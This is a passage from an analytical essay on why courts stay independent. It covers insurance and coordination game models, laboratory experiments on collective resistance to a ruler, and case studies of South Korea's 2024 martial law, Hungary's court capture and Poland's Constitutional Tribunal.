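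The result changes quickly when one party is stronger. A party that expects to govern a share *p* of the time gets an average payoff of 10*p* − 14(1 − *p*) after a breakdown.

| Share of time the stronger party expects to govern | Its average payoff per period after a breakdown | Value of next period, relative to today's, needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 | 0.83 |
| 55% | −0.8 | 0.93 |
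| 58.3% | 0 | Restraint fails at any value |
| 70% | +2.8 | Restraint fails at any value |

If the stronger party expects to govern 70 per cent of the time, it does better without a court even in the long run, so it never restrains itself. The break-even share is 14/24, or about 58 per cent. For both parties to restrain themselves, each must expect to govern between about 42 and 58 per cent of the time.

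Moderate doctrine matters because a biased court gives the party it disfavors less reason to obey. Suppose the two parties are equal and the court's rulings reduce one party's payoff by 2 in every period. That party loses as much by obeying as it would on average after a breakdown, so it may as well take the immediate gain of 10. The game represents risk aversion by making the loser's loss, 14, larger than the winner's gain, 10. If the loser lost only 10, two equal parties would break even on average after a breakdown, and neither would have reason to give up the immediate gain.

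The severity of losing also matters in the game. Epperly and Zeng's *Supplemental information for "The Demand for Insurance"* includes this in its own model, where the demand for independent courts depends on both the chance of losing office and how bad the loss would be. If losing under unrestrained rule meant a loss of 30 instead of 14, because former leaders went to prison, the break-even share would rise to 75 per cent, and even a fairly dominant party would want protection.

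### Courts that are weakest where rivals are weakest

If the insurance theory is correct, judicial independence is least secure in the countries that most need it. Madison wanted a more independent institution where society had fewer competing interests, but such a society also has fewer politicians with a reason to keep that institution independent. Courts and political competition then tend to fail as checks in the same countries.

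Mexico fits this prediction. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed for 65 years when it strengthened the Supreme Court in 1994. As Aydın recounts, the political scientist Jodi Finkel attributes the reform to the PRI's fear that it would lose power, as it did in 2000. In 2024 a new dominant party, Morena, amended the constitution to replace appointed judges with elected ones.

A court can still outlast the rivalry that produced it, because judges with long terms may remain in office after one party becomes dominant, and replacing them takes time. This may give the opposition a few years to recover. The theory is also consistent with courts adding protection in a competitive country. Politicians accept the court to protect themselves, but a judge who is free to rule for the opposition may also be free to rule for a prisoner whom neither party cares about.

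### Competition that harms courts

In the game, breaking the rules doesn't affect who wins the next election, but in reality a friendly court can disqualify opponents or close their newspapers. If controlling the court raises a party's expected share of time in office from 50 to 60 per cent, its average payoff after a breakdown rises from −2 to +0.4. The party then has no reason to restrain itself, and the threat of losing office, which was supposed to deter it from seizing the court, gives it a reason to do so.

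Popova's *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies* compares Russian and Ukrainian court decisions on who could register as a candidate in parliamentary elections in 2002 and 2003. Ukraine's elections were more competitive, but its courts were less independent. Popova's explanation is that weak incumbents need favourable rulings in more cases, but lose no more by pressuring judges than strong incumbents do. Two countries can't establish a general rule, but the comparison shows that competitive elections are not enough to make courts independent.

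Aydın tested the idea on 97 countries that held contested elections, using averages for 2000 to 2008. She measured competition by how close the two largest parties or blocs were in seats, and judicial independence by experts' survey ratings from 0 to 10. As competition rose from its lowest to its highest level, predicted independence rose from about 4 to 7 in a country with strong civil liberties, and fell from about 6 to 2 in one with weak liberties. She explains the difference by arguing that a government that attacks judges risks losing votes where the press is free and people trust the courts. When Carlos Menem, Argentina's president in the 1990s, asked why he should be "the only president in fifty years who hasn't had his own court", he evidently saw little such risk.

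The negative result is less secure than the positive one. It was statistically significant only among countries in the bottom third of Aydın's scale of liberties. Cameroon, where Paul Biya had been president since 1982, had the lowest score, and politicians there probably did not face the electoral competition the theory describes. Aydın also compared countries with one another instead of following each one over time, so she could not rule out that independent courts had made elections more competitive. She found no significant link between constitutional guarantees of judicial independence and independence in practice.

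Other researchers have reached different conclusions about undemocratic countries. Epperly (2019), in *The Political Foundations of Judicial Independence in Dictatorship and Democracy*, finds that competition helps courts more in autocracies than in democracies, because autocrats have more to fear from losing power. Davis (2024), in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, also argues that autocrats are more likely to tolerate or create independent courts when they see a higher risk of losing office. But Randazzo, Gibler and Reid, who studied about 145 countries over 40 years in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, think that insurance does not adequately explain judicial independence until a state democratises. They find that independent courts are more likely in democracies when governments are at greatest risk of losing.

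The disagreement makes sense if fear of losing office gives leaders conflicting motives. A leader who expects prison if he loses an election has a strong reason to want fair judges and an equally strong reason to make sure he doesn't lose. Which motive he acts on may depend on whether he thinks he can still control the result. The theory also assumes that courts protect former leaders. Epperly (2022) says in *The Provision of Insurance?* that few scholars had examined this assumption. In his 2019 book, he concludes that courts can and do protect them.

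*Political Competition and Judicial Independence* offers another explanation for the link between competition and free courts, in which competition for seats makes it harder for legislators to enact their programmes, whatever the chance of a change of government. A legislature divided among many parties also makes intervention by courts more likely. Even in democracies, then, the link doesn't prove that politicians protect courts in case they lose office. If a court gains power because politicians can't act, it could lose that power as soon as one party wins a solid majority.

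### Independence without close rivals

Some courts have stayed independent under parties that had little reason to fear defeat. The Botswana Democratic Party won every national election from independence in 1966 until 2024. In 2006, when it held more than three-quarters of the elected seats in parliament, the High Court ruled that the government had unlawfully removed San people from land in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. The San were a small, poor minority with few powerful allies in the country, though foreign campaigners supported them. The government then let only the people named in the case return freely, but the San had still won something in court that party competition had not given them.

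A dominant party may have other reasons to keep its courts independent. Aydın lists several that scholars have proposed, including attracting foreign investors, monitoring lower officials and letting politicians avoid blame for unpopular decisions. These reasons don't depend on a close election, so weak party competition need not mean a weak court.

Japan shows that judicial independence can also vary from one kind of case to another. The Liberal Democratic Party governed without interruption from 1955 to 1993. *Ramseyer-Rasmusen Judicial Independence Book* (2006) reports that judges' later careers suffered when a higher court reversed them, but not when they ruled for taxpayers against the tax office. Ramseyer and Rasmusen infer that the government cared more about accuracy than about winning tax cases. They also recount that radicals in the late 1960s complained that leftist judges who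 defied the party ended up in remote posts, and their own research on politically charged cases gave that complaint some support. A government can apparently leave judges free in routine disputes while penalizing those who defy it in cases that threaten it.

Ran Hirschl's *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), a study of how courts gained power in Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa, argues that established elites strengthened the courts as insurance for their own interests when they feared that elections would turn against them. In South Africa, the National Party had long resisted a bill of rights but came to support one as the end of white minority rule approached.

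The South African case supports the idea that departing rulers want insurance, but it doesn't fit the repeated game. The National Party won about 20 per cent of the vote in 1994 and had little prospect of governing alone again. On the game's numbers, the African National Congress (ANC) would have gained by ignoring the court from the start, but it accepted the court. White South Africans still had most of the country's capital and many senior posts in the army and civil service, so they could resist without winning elections. The ANC had also long been committed to a charter of rights.

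Hirschl concluded that the strengthened courts were more willing to protect individuals from state interference than to support redistribution to the poor. His finding resembles Dahl's list of rulings for slaveholders and employers, but the courts Hirschl studied did not always favor the privileged. In 1995, for example, South Africa's new court abolished the death penalty, which had been imposed mostly on poor Black defendants.

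## How legal rules help rivals resist a ruler together

Parties may leave judges alone because they expect to need them later. But if a ruler decides to ignore a court, only people with votes, money or arms can stop him. Groups that could stop him together often fail because they don't trust each other to act. The strongest theoretical case for formal checks is that a legal rule can help them overcome that distrust.

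### A ruler and two groups

The best-known version of the argument is political scientist Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), which treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler can abuse either or both of two groups. Each group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both join, so the ruler can abuse one group and share the proceeds with the other to keep it from resisting.

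*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) bases the game's payoffs on Weingast's work. Each cell below lists the payoffs to the ruler, group A and group B, in that order. The payoffs for abusing only B mirror those for abusing only A.

| What the ruler does | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
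| Abuses nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Abuses A and shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Abuses both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler abuses a group, the group loses 6, and nobody receives half of that. The ruler keeps the other 3, or keeps 2 and gives 1 to the group whose support he wants.

Suppose they play only once and the ruler abuses both groups. Each group does better by resisting if the other resists (7 instead of 2) and by submitting if the other submits (2 instead of 1). Both groups resisting and both submitting are therefore *equilibria* at this point, meaning that neither group gains by changing its choice alone. A group does better on average by resisting if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will join.

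If the ruler abuses only A, however, B gets 9 by submitting and at most 8 by resisting. B therefore submits, so A does too. The ruler can always get 8 this way and has no reason to settle for 6. The whole game therefore has three equilibria (leaving aside strategies that involve chance): he abuses both groups, only A or only B. A rule that merely united the groups against an attack on both would push him towards attacking only one.

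Repeating the game can change B's choice. Suppose both groups resist every abuse until one of them fails to, after which neither resists and the ruler abuses both in every round. B then gets 9 now and 2 in every later round if it submits, or 7 now and 8 in every later round if it joins A in resisting. B does better by joining if it values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. The ruler expects to get 0 if he abuses either group, so he leaves both alone.

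This depends on B fearing that the ruler will target it next. If B expects to keep getting 9 from the ruler forever, it has no material reason to accept 8 instead.

### Why a clear public rule helps

Groups in real politics also disagree about what counts as abuse. When a government arrests a newspaper owner for tax fraud, his readers may see persecution while everyone else sees an ordinary prosecution. Even if both groups privately think the ruler has gone too far, each may decide not to protest because it doubts that the other agrees.

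The payoffs show how much confidence each group needs. The table assumes that resistance collapses for good if either group fails to join.

| Value of the next round, relative to this one | Chance of B joining that A needs | Chance of A joining that B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 0.33 | 11% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 4% |

The victim needs little encouragement to resist because it has little left to lose. B has more to lose, so unless it is very patient, it needs much better evidence that A will fight.

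A clear public rule can supply some of that evidence. "No tax without parliament's consent" ties resistance to an event that everyone can observe. Each group knows the rule and knows that the other knows it, so a tax decreed without consent gives both the same occasion to act. A limit that both groups recognise may protect them better than separate ideas of the right limit, even if the shared one is slightly wrong.

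The rule may allow rivals to stop abuses they would otherwise have failed to stop, even though it gives neither side more soldiers or money.

### What a court adds to a written rule

Written rules rarely settle every case. A constitution may let the government close newspapers that endanger public order, and the two groups may disagree about whether a particular newspaper did. A court can decide the dispute. Its judgment is public and dated, so both groups learn at the same time whether the ruler has broken the constitution, and any refusal to obey is easy to see.

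The reasons in a judgment may matter as much as the result. Suppose a ruler acts against A's newspaper for criticising the army, and judges reject the claim that such criticism endangers public order. B's newspaper can criticise the army too, so B learns from the judgment that the ruler could use the same power against B. B then has a reason to care about A's case even if it dislikes A.

Courts add less when the text is already clear. If a constitution limits presidents to two terms and a president starts a third, people can recognize the violation without a judge. A court is most useful where the rule is unclear but both groups trust the judges to interpret it.

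### Why powerful people obey

In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson asks why a popular president would accept a constitutional limit on a war that he and most of the country consider vital. Thomas Hobbes thought a sovereign cannot bind himself, because he can repeal any law that troubles him.

Levinson thinks Madison never adequately explained why officials would want to defend constitutional values, or why the arrangement that gave them power would be hard to overturn. In 1980, the political scientist William Riker raised a similar problem for theories that rely on stable institutions. A majority that wants a different policy can also want different institutions, so the institutions may be no more stable than the policies they produce.

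Part of Levinson's answer is that political actors who deal with one another repeatedly can keep promises without an outside enforcer. States, for example, often observe treaties because they value their reputations and expect others to reciprocate. He also argues that a settled procedure saves everyone from fighting over the rules before every decision. When having some rule matters more than which rule it is, even people who would have chosen a different one gain from keeping it. Someone who loses a vote on taxes may win the next one on schools, and so has a reason to defend the voting procedure even while opposing the tax.

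Rulers can benefit from being bound, too. Levinson describes an argument by Weingast and the economist Douglass North about the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which the English Parliament replaced King James II with William of Orange and his wife Mary. They argue that because Parliament then gained control of the Crown's finances and judges became more independent, lenders had less fear of default, and the government could borrow more at lower interest. But Levinson also cites David Stasavage's finding that these rules made the government's promises to repay more credible when creditors' allies held power in Parliament.

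In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, Chafetz objects that Levinson relies too heavily on material interests. He thinks people may also obey because they feel morally obliged to accept the community's decision about the public good. If enough people feel this way, B may resist an abuse that benefits it, and the ruler may need to fear resistance even when the payoffs alone would not produce it.

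### What rivals may have no reason to do

Coordination is only part of what courts offer. Judges can also act where organised rivals have little to gain.

Courts can hear one person without allies, even someone no political party would campaign for. In 1961 Florida tried Clarence Gideon, a poor man, for breaking into a pool hall and didn't give him a lawyer. He wrote to the US Supreme Court by hand from prison. In 1963 the Court ruled that states must provide lawyers to defendants who face serious charges and can't afford one, and a jury acquitted him at his second trial. Twenty-two states supported him before the Supreme Court, but only after the justices had agreed to hear his case.

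Courts can force disclosure when rivals all keep the same secret. American cigarette companies competed for smokers, but from the 1950s they cooperated in disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and none wanted to expose the others. In a lawsuit by Minnesota and a health insurer, settled in 1998, the court made the industry produce about 35 million pages of internal documents, which gave outsiders information that decades of competition had not revealed.

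Delay can also help by giving opponents time, as it did in Memphis, Tennessee. In the late 1960s, federal, state and city officials backed a motorway through the city's Overton Park. A small group of residents sued, and in 1971 the Supreme Court sent the decision back for closer review. The transportation secretary refused approval in 1973, and the state dropped the route in 1981. Delay can protect the wrong side too, as it did when the Court postponed a national ban on child labour.

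In each case, the losing side was powerful enough that, in theory, it might not have complied, but open defiance would have harmed it far more than losing. People like Gideon benefit from a habit of obedience that larger groups uphold. This protection is most reliable when the stakes for the powerful are modest. These cases are weaker evidence of whether a ruler will obey a judgment that could end his rule.

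### When the ruler buys off one group

Cason and Mui tested the hardest part of the game with 522 students at universities in the United States and Australia. Participants played in threes, one as the ruler and two as the groups he could abuse. The instructions used neutral words, and participants earned real money. In some sessions, the two who could be abused could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist before they chose, but these messages were not binding. The table excludes the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning.

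| How long groups stayed together | Abuse without messages | Abuse with messages | Joint resistance without messages | Joint resistance with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| A random number, eight on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Abuse is the share of rounds in which the ruler abused someone. Joint resistance is the share of attacks on a single group that both groups resisted.

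Messages reduced abuse in every setting, although the evidence was weaker for the eight-round games. Abuse was still common. In sessions where groups stayed together for 50 rounds and could send messages, the rate of abuse ranged from 10 to 94 per cent.

An attack on both groups was much easier to defeat. In the first ten rounds, the groups jointly resisted 69 per cent of such attacks. Rulers learned to avoid them, and after that more than 95 per cent of abuses targeted only one group.

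Whether the victim got help depended mostly on the group the ruler had paid. Across all four settings, joint resistance followed in 25 of the 1,107 cases where only the victim announced that it would resist, and in 337 of the 571 cases where both groups did. A court ruling could be more like the victim's announcement alone than a joint one, because it establishes that the victim has a grievance but doesn't show whether the paid group will act on it.

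Some favoured participants resisted even though it left them worse off, including in one-round games, where they could expect no direct return. This gives some support to Chafetz's argument that people act on more than material interest. It is weaker evidence that they would resist a ruler who can imprison them.

Repetition also helped rulers. Weingast's solution relies on the groups punishing each other for failing to resist, but a ruler can remember who resisted too. Cason and Mui found that when a favoured participant resisted, rulers tended to target that participant next. They then ran eight-round games, without messages, in which the ruler couldn't track which participant was which. Resistance by favoured participants rose from 12.8 to 30.2 per cent, and joint resistance from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. This suggests that formal rules can encourage resistance by hiding who resisted, as a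 secret ballot does.

Rulers can exploit open communication. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007), which reports the earlier experiment behind the one-round figures above, found that rulers who could read the messages used them to choose their targets. A court ruling publicly identifies the abuse without listing the people who plan to resist, so it may offer some of the benefits of communication at less risk.

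These experiments are only indirect evidence for courts. Nobody announced a public rule or issued a ruling, and participants always learned exactly what the ruler had done, so they did not face the uncertainty that a clear rule is supposed to reduce. The results show that groups resist more when they know each other's intentions, but this knowledge often isn't enough to defeat a ruler who pays one of them.

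### When groups don't trust the court

Polarisation, the division of politics into hostile camps, weakens the mechanism partly because members of B may enjoy seeing A suffer. If B gains an extra 3 whenever the ruler successfully abuses A, it must value the next round at least 62.5 per cent as much as the present one for joining A to be worthwhile, compared with 25 per cent without that gain.

B may also think the judges are on A's side, so a judgment that would unite rivals in another country may only confirm each camp's suspicions in theirs. Suppose B sees an even chance that the ruler's act was illegal. If B thinks the court would rule against this ruler whatever he did, a ruling against him leaves B's estimate at 50 per cent. But if B thinks the court condemns 90 per cent of illegal acts and only 10 per cent of legal ones, the same ruling raises B's estimate to 90 per cent.

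A ruling is more persuasive when judges act against their apparent loyalties. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court unanimously ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tapes of his conversations. Nixon had appointed three of the eight justices who took part, including the chief justice, who wrote the opinion. One tape showed that he had approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation of the Watergate burglary. Ten Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee had voted against every article of impeachment in July. After Nixon released the tape on 5 August, all ten said they would support impeaching him, and he resigned on 9 August.

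The case fits the coordination theory well, except that the Republicans changed their minds when they learned what was on the tape, not when the justices ruled. The Court's power to force disclosure seems to have mattered more here than its legal reasoning. Nixon also chose to comply, perhaps because he expected Congress to remove him if he didn't.

### When judges approve the abuse

Dahl thought that courts lend legitimacy to a ruling coalition, and this legitimacy is a serious problem for the theory that legal rules help rivals resist together. When a court rules in the ruler's favor, groups that were ready to act may conclude that the others no longer will. A court that the ruler has filled with allies can therefore be worse for joint resistance than having no court.

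Weingast applies his game to England before the Glorious Revolution, and *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) uses the period as a main example of how constitutions often emerge from crises. In the early 1680s Charles II removed his Whig opponents from town governments with the support of their rivals, the Tories. His brother James II, a Catholic, wanted to appoint Catholics to offices that the law closed to them. James dismissed several judges who might have objected, and in 1686 the court upheld his power to exempt individuals from the law. He then turned on the Tories as well and removed many from local office.

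In June 1688 James prosecuted seven bishops for petitioning against his claim that he could suspend laws. A jury acquitted them on 30 June, and crowds celebrated in London. On the same day, seven prominent men, Whigs and Tories among them, signed a letter inviting William of Orange to intervene. James's attack on his own former supporters explains the alliance between the two parties better than the verdict does, since William had been preparing an invasion since the spring. William brought an army of about 15,000. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then listed what the king could not do, including suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament, which gave both parties a common standard for the future.

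The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime in the United States to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, Congress or the president. Judges from the governing Federalist party enforced it against opposition editors. Thomas Jefferson's supporters argued that the act violated the First Amendment. Econlib credits the Constitution's survival partly to Federalist voters who agreed with Jefferson that their own party had used its powers illegitimately, and who helped defeat President John Adams in 1800.

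If that account is right, the written rule helped people unite even though judges had said it was not violated. The evidence is limited because nobody surveyed the voters, legislatures chose the presidential electors in most states, and the Federalists were divided. Jefferson won by 73 electoral votes to 65, and the act expired in March 1801, after several editors had served their sentences.

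## What courts did when leaders overreached: four countries

If courts help people resist a ruler, democracies with independent courts should be less likely to slide into authoritarian rule. They are less likely to do so in the large cross-national studies, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference the courts cause.

Gibler and Randazzo (2011), in *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding*, compared 163 countries from 1960 to 2000 and concluded that established independent judiciaries prevent moves toward authoritarian rule in every type of state. Countries with newly formed courts, however, were more likely to see their regimes collapse. New courts may have too little public support to be useful. But countries often create them just after a dictatorship or a war, when the country is fragile whatever the judges do.

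Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, asked separately whether a democracy avoids decline and whether it survives once decline has begun. They used an index based on Dahl's polyarchy from V-Dem, a research project in Gothenburg that collects country experts' ratings. They counted a sustained fall of at least 0.1 in the index as an episode of decline, and found 96 episodes in 64 countries between 1900 and 2019. Democracy survived in only 19 (23 per cent) of the 84 episodes that were over by the end of 2019.

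Countries with stronger judicial constraints on the executive did better at both stages, and the difference was clearest once decline had begun. Legislative oversight had no statistically significant association with either outcome. Boese and colleagues say this supports the view that courts are the "last bulwark" against autocracy.

That would challenge Dahl's view, but the result is hard to interpret because V-Dem's index of judicial constraints combines the independence of judges with whether the executive obeys the courts and respects the constitution. A president who respects the constitution raises the score even if his country's judges are timid, and he is also less likely to destroy democracy. Boese and colleagues measured the constraints a year before the outcome to reduce the risk of treating a ruler's attack on the courts as a cause of the decline when it was part of it. A year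 may not be enough, since the completed episodes lasted almost five years on average, and Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claim.

### Strong courts or secure democracies

The causation could also run the other way, with secure democracies producing strong courts. Suppose 50 democracies are secure and 50 are shaky. Over some period, 10 per cent of the secure ones and 50 per cent of the shaky ones collapse, whether or not their courts are strong. If 40 of the secure democracies and 10 of the shaky ones have strong courts, 9 of the 50 with strong courts collapse, compared with 21 of the 50 without them. A researcher who couldn't observe security directly would conclude that strong courts cut the risk by more than half.

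Some evidence suggests that courts grow stronger because democracy lasts. *Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?* (Staton, Reenock and colleagues, 2018) found that judges' independence in practice rises quickly for about 20 years after a country becomes democratic and keeps rising for decades, while formal guarantees of independence hardly change. The study detected no effect on independence when countries added a guarantee such as life tenure or a protected salary. However, it had only 6 to 18 instances of each reform, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

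Courts may also look protective because leaders attack them late. Haggard and his colleagues found that attacks on courts between 1990 and 2021 were much more likely to begin after other constraints on the executive had weakened. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes a similar pattern in data from 98 countries. A court that is still independent may therefore be a sign that a leader has not yet beaten his other opponents.

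An independent court can even contribute to a breakdown. Staton and colleagues point out that the plotters who overthrew the presidents of Chile in 1973 and Honduras in 2009 used the presidents' conflicts with their supreme courts to justify the coups.

Averages across countries don't show the order of events, which matters a great deal here. Within a single country, we can ask who acted first, what the court added, and who made sure its rulings were followed.

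### South Korea: legislators came first

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. He sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Yoon has since argued that he only meant to warn it against abusing its legislative power, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

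South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. The Los Angeles Times article *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) describes how lawmakers broke through the armed blockade to vote. Of the 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, and all voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. The cabinet lifted it about six hours after it began.

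No court had time to act that night. The formal check that worked was the legislators' vote, which they could hold only because other people resisted too. Crowds gathered at the gates, the leader of Yoon's party condemned the decree, and many soldiers carried out their orders slowly or not at all. The Constitutional Court later credited the citizens and the reluctant soldiers with making the vote possible. The case is also an exception to the finding that legislative constraints make no difference, although Yoon tried to seize power suddenly, while most of the declines that Boese and colleagues studied took years.

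The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote. A second attempt succeeded on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than the required two-thirds, and suspended him from office. Removing him permanently required the agreement of at least six Constitutional Court justices, but three of the court's nine seats were empty. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill them. The Assembly then impeached Han, and his replacement appointed two justices.

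On 4 April 2025 all eight justices, including one Yoon had nominated, voted to remove him. They found that the decree had no legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures. His term would otherwise have run until May 2027. If the constitution had let two-thirds of the legislature remove a president, he would have lost office in December, so the court was not obviously necessary for removing him. It probably contributed more by settling the dispute. Many of Yoon's supporters distrusted the Assembly, but his party accepted the court's unanimous judgment, and the country held an early election in June.

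Investigators obtained a warrant to arrest Yoon and went to his residence in January 2025, but presidential guards blocked them with barricades, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. The police returned on 15 January with a much larger force. Most of the guards stood aside, and Yoon became the first sitting South Korean president to be arrested. The warrant gave the police legal authority, but the arrest depended on the number of officers willing to act on it and the guards' unwillingness to fight them.

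A Seoul court sentenced former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol to life in prison for insurrection on 19 February 2026. According to Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean*, the court found that he had unlawfully used troops and police to take over the legislature and arrest political opponents. He has appealed, and a ruling on the appeal is due on 26 January 2027. The Supreme Court has already upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his guards to resist arrest. In a third case, Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that judges reduced his 30-year sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law.

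Courts have also punished the people who helped Yoon. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports sentences of 15 years for Han, Yoon's prime minister, and 30 for Kim Yong-hyun, his defence minister. These penalties could make the next president's ministers and generals less willing to cooperate, which would add protection beyond what the Assembly did. They are weak evidence of how brave the judges would have been against a president still in power, because Yoon's opponents had won the election before any of the trials ended.

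### Hungary: a majority that could rewrite the rules

*Court capture* means filling or restructuring a court so that it serves the ruler it is meant to restrain. Sobreira (2025) notes in *How Courts Die* that modern democracies tend to end gradually, often with court capture as one of the steps. Hungary is the best-known recent example.

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won about 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in Parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution without anyone else's consent. Fidesz first changed how constitutional judges were appointed. *Alkotmánybíróság*, in the Hungarian daily Népszava, explains that until then a committee in which each party group had equal weight nominated the judges, so the parties usually had to compromise. Fidesz gave itself control of the committee, then enlarged the court from 11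 judges to 15.

The judges resisted at first. In October 2010 they struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance pay. Parliament passed the tax again and took away most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. In 2012 the court ruled against a law that had forced several hundred ordinary judges into early retirement, but most of them had already lost their posts. The following year Parliament added to the constitution several measures that the court had rejected, and barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. By then Fidesz had chosen most of the court's members.

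No domestic body could keep these rulings in force, because one coalition passed the laws, amended the constitution and chose the judges. The opposition was split between the left and the far right and had too few seats to block the coalition. The European Union's Court of Justice also ruled against the early retirements. Hungary had to offer the judges reinstatement or compensation, but few got their old positions back.

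Orbán lost the April 2026 election despite the captured court. Tisza, a new conservative party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won a two-thirds majority of its own. Orbán's rivals recovered without help from the country's highest court, but only after he had governed for 16 years.

Magyar asked the constitutional judges to resign, and they refused. On 13 July, Parliament amended the constitution to remove the country's president, Tamás Sulyok, a former head of the Constitutional Court. The vote was 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting, according to an agency caption in *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke* (Šaravanja, 2026). The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges and shortened new terms from 12 years to nine. A limit on how long anyone could serve in Parliament disqualified a fifth judge, Csaba Hende,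 a former Fidesz politician.

Four judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt, reached the new age limit and left on 1 September. Two weeks later Parliament elected five new judges, each by 137 votes to 6, including one for a seat that would fall vacant in November (Népszava, *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság tagjait*). Tisza had now chosen the judges for six of the court's 15 seats, including one elected in July. According to Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes* (2026), the age limit should remove five more of the earlier judges within two years.

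Observers disagree about whether this rescues the court or captures it again. Analysts cited by Infobae consider the new judges independent, and one of the judges had been legal director of the Hungarian branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissals of Sulyok and Polt "perilous but necessary". Fidesz says the removals were unconstitutional and refused to nominate anyone, according to HírTv's *Toroczkai László* (2026).

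The objection from human rights groups is harder to dismiss, because they have no stake in Fidesz's survival. Amnesty International's Hungarian branch and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee accepted that Tisza's first nominee was qualified, but they pointed out that Tisza had kept Fidesz's nomination method, which lets one party choose every judge. Good judges chosen this way may still rule against Magyar, but if they do so on something he cares about, he has the votes to amend the constitution again. Even after the change of government, one election winner can easily change every rule that protects the court.

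### Poland: a captured tribunal and a lost election

In Poland, Civic Platform, a centre-right party that later posed as the Constitutional Tribunal's defender, made the first questionable move. Expecting to lose the October 2015 election, it passed a law in June that allowed it to choose five new judges for the tribunal, including two for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament had met. Staton and colleagues calculate that Civic Platform would then have appointed 14 of the 15 judges.

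President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the opposition Law and Justice party (PiS), refused to swear in any of the five judges. PiS won the election, annulled the appointments and on 2 December elected five judges of its own, although the Tribunal had asked it to wait. Duda swore them in at once. The next day the Tribunal ruled that three of the original five were validly elected. The judgment was fairly balanced, since it also rejected Civic Platform's claim to the other two seats, but Duda still refused to swear in the three.

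PiS's majority was too narrow to amend the constitution as Fidesz had done, so it relied on ordinary laws and defiance. It cut the Tribunal's budget by about 10 per cent. In March 2016, when the judges struck down a law that would have paralysed their work, the government refused to publish the ruling, which kept it from formally taking effect. When the term of the Tribunal's independent president ended that December, PiS put an ally in charge.

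The Tribunal's judgments had therefore been clear and public, which should help people resist, according to the coordination argument. Large crowds protested, but the police, ministries and parliamentary majority stayed with the government. PiS voters also had an understandable reason to distrust the court, because the party's opponents had just tried to fill it. In survey experiments across nine European countries, Engst and Gschwend found broad public support for independent courts, but polarisation and falling trust in the courts strained that support.

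PiS did not gain control over elections. The opposition kept most large cities and won a narrow majority in the Senate in 2019. Private broadcasters still criticised the government, and the EU withheld money over the treatment of judges. The 2023 campaign was unfair because state television openly favoured PiS, but about 74 per cent of voters turned out. PiS remained the largest party but lost its majority. Its rivals removed it from government without help from the Tribunal, and Donald Tusk of Civic Platform became prime minister in December.

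They have not been able to repair the Tribunal. Its judges serve nine-year terms, which were meant to protect their independence but have also kept PiS's appointees in office. Duda did not sign laws that would have reformed it. Karol Nawrocki, elected president in June 2025 with PiS's support, can veto such laws, and Tusk's coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override him. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court. When the lower house elected six new judges in March 2026, Nawrocki initially swore in only two of them, much as Duda had refused to swear in Civic Platform's judges a decade before. Tusk's government has refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings, a tactic it condemned when PiS used it.

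An attack on the courts may resume after the leader behind it loses an election. Kaufman (2025) reviews the troubling record of countries that voted out a leader who had weakened their democracy, including the United States, where Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

### When judges help the ruler

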